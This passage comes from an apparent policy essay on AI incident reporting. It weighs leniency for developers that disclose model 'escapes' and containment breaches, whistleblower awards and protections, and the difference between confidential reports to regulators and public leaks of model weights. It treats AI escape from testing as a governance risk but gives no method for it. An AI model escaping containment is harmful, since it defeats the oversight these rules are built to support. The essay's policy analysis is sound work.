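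Regulators would also need to interpret the total number of reported escapes carefully, because the developer that searches hardest for escapes may report the most, even if its tests are safer than its competitors'.

### The case against leniency

Admati and colleagues argue that discounts for self-reporting can increase the total harm companies do. In their model, a company chooses how much profitable misconduct to commit and has a 40% chance of being caught in each period. If caught, it pays a fine based on all its profits from the misconduct so far. If it confesses, it pays less but has to stop. The table shows the total expected harm, in arbitrary units, in one of their numerical examples.

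| Fine rate | No discount | 50% discount | 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| 1.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.0 |

The discount makes the company confess sooner, but it also makes the misconduct more profitable, so the company does more harm in each period. At the highest fine rate, a 50% discount nearly triples the level of harmful activity and increases total harm by 17%. At the lower rates, discounts reduce harm by no more than 2%, and raising the fine would reduce it much more. When the opportunity for misconduct arises only once, discounts never reduce harm in this model.

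These findings seem to contradict Kaplow and Shavell because the two models assume different discounts. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an offender who reports pays what a silent offender would expect to pay. In the model by Admati and colleagues, a silent company continues until the authorities catch it, so it eventually owes the full fine. A 50% discount for reporting therefore saves the company money, and it offends more.

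Their deterrence model fits unapproved internal use of a profitable AI model better than it fits an accidental escape. A company doesn't plan how many accidents to have, but it does decide how much to spend on preventing them, and a generous discount for self-reporting would weaken its reason to spend. The deterrence model also leaves out the cost of investigations and the chance that an early warning would help victims protect themselves.

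American prosecutors have recently become more lenient toward companies that report their own misconduct. According to Admati and colleagues, the Justice Department announced in May 2025 that it would not charge companies that voluntarily reported misconduct, cooperated fully and put matters right. A year later, federal prosecutors in Manhattan offered not to prosecute, fine or seek forfeiture from companies that reported fraud. The offer applies even if senior leaders took part or the press had already exposed the fraud, provided the company makes "reasonable best efforts" to compensate the victims. Prosecutors learn much less from a confession made after the press has reported the fraud than from an early one.

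Companies can also use leniency strategically. FREE Policy Briefs reports that the EU programme gave 52% of convicted cartel members discounts averaging 45%. Many of those companies cannot have been the first to confess. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows that, in theory, a company might form a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product and report it to protect a more valuable one. An AI developer could similarly report trivial incidents to look open while hiding a serious one.

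The aviation rules suggest some safeguards, such as a short reporting deadline and no leniency for deliberate violations. The five-year limit is harder to copy. It would stop a developer from repeatedly avoiding penalties for careless breaches by reporting them, but a developer that had already used its leniency would have a strong reason to hide the next breach. A smaller reduction in penalties for repeat offenders might be better than none. Victims should be able to claim compensation whether or not the developer receives leniency.

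### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Employees can report what their company hides. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the government often pays whistleblowers part of the money it recovers, and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so awards may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities.

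Whistleblower awards may also deter misconduct. Since 2010, an American law has offered whistleblowers 10–30% of the money collected in securities cases with penalties above $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly covered by this kind of law with companies already covered by similar state laws. They estimated that the new law reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 12–22%. The estimate is uncertain because researchers cannot observe undetected fraud.

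SB 53 offers no awards to whistleblowers, and if it did, 30% of its maximum fine would be only $300,000, which would hardly compensate an engineer for a lost career. Under the Incident Reporting Act, a developer that hid an escape for 30 days could owe up to $60 million, and 30% of that would be $18 million. An award that large might tempt someone to let a problem grow before reporting it. Hours matter during a containment breach, so any award should require the employee to immediately alert somebody who can stop the test.

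SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

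But these protections apply only to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models, or a contractor who runs tests, may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected violations of the law, but it gives them little help if the danger they report doesn't involve breaking the law.

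Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover many more people. It would protect employees and contractors who reported a violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and could not waive these rights in an employment contract. The Incident Reporting Act and the Kill Switch Act contain no comparable protection for employees who contact the government themselves.

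### Telling a regulator and releasing the weights

An engineer who believes a model is dangerous can usually explain why without handing over the model. A regulator could work out where to look from test results, internal warnings and the names of the people who ignored them. If the engineer is wrong about the danger, the company would face an unnecessary investigation, whereas nobody can take back weights the engineer has posted, even if the engineer was wrong about who would misuse them.

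| What an employee discloses | To a regulator in confidence | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and internal warnings | Can start an investigation at little risk | Informs the public but may reveal trade secrets |
| A flaw in the developer's security | Lets officials press for a repair | May help a thief |
| Model weights | Creates another copy to guard, usually without need | Cannot be reversed |

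A broad ban on leaking would not account for these differences. If a law punished anyone who disclosed confidential information about an advanced model without the developer's permission, an engineer who emailed the results of a failed safety test to the attorney general would commit the same offence as one who posted the weights online. The ban would probably silence cautious employees first and give those who act on conviction less reason to choose the safer kind of disclosure.

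Federal trade secrets law already lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This exception would protect an engineer who sent the attorney general evidence that a developer had ignored its published safety framework. It would not clearly protect an engineer who reported a danger that broke no law, and many AI dangers are legal. The exception also covers only liability under trade secrets law, so a new offence of leaking would need its own exception.

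Employees also need to know that the exception exists. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. A confidentiality agreement can deter a lawful report even if no court would enforce it, because few engineers will hire a lawyer to check whether it is enforceable.

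Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by banning only the transfer of weights. The Incident Reporting Act defines these as the numbers or other internal artifacts sufficient to reproduce a model or enable its use. A criminal ban based on a similar definition would not cover test results or most internal messages. It would need an explicit exception for reports of security flaws, because an official may need a password or code to confirm the flaw.

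Some employees may still think that officials will not believe them unless they hand over the model. The safest solution is to let the regulator demand access from the developer, which can then provide it under controlled conditions. An engineer who carried the files out on a drive, even if only to give them to the government, would create a copy that somebody else could steal.
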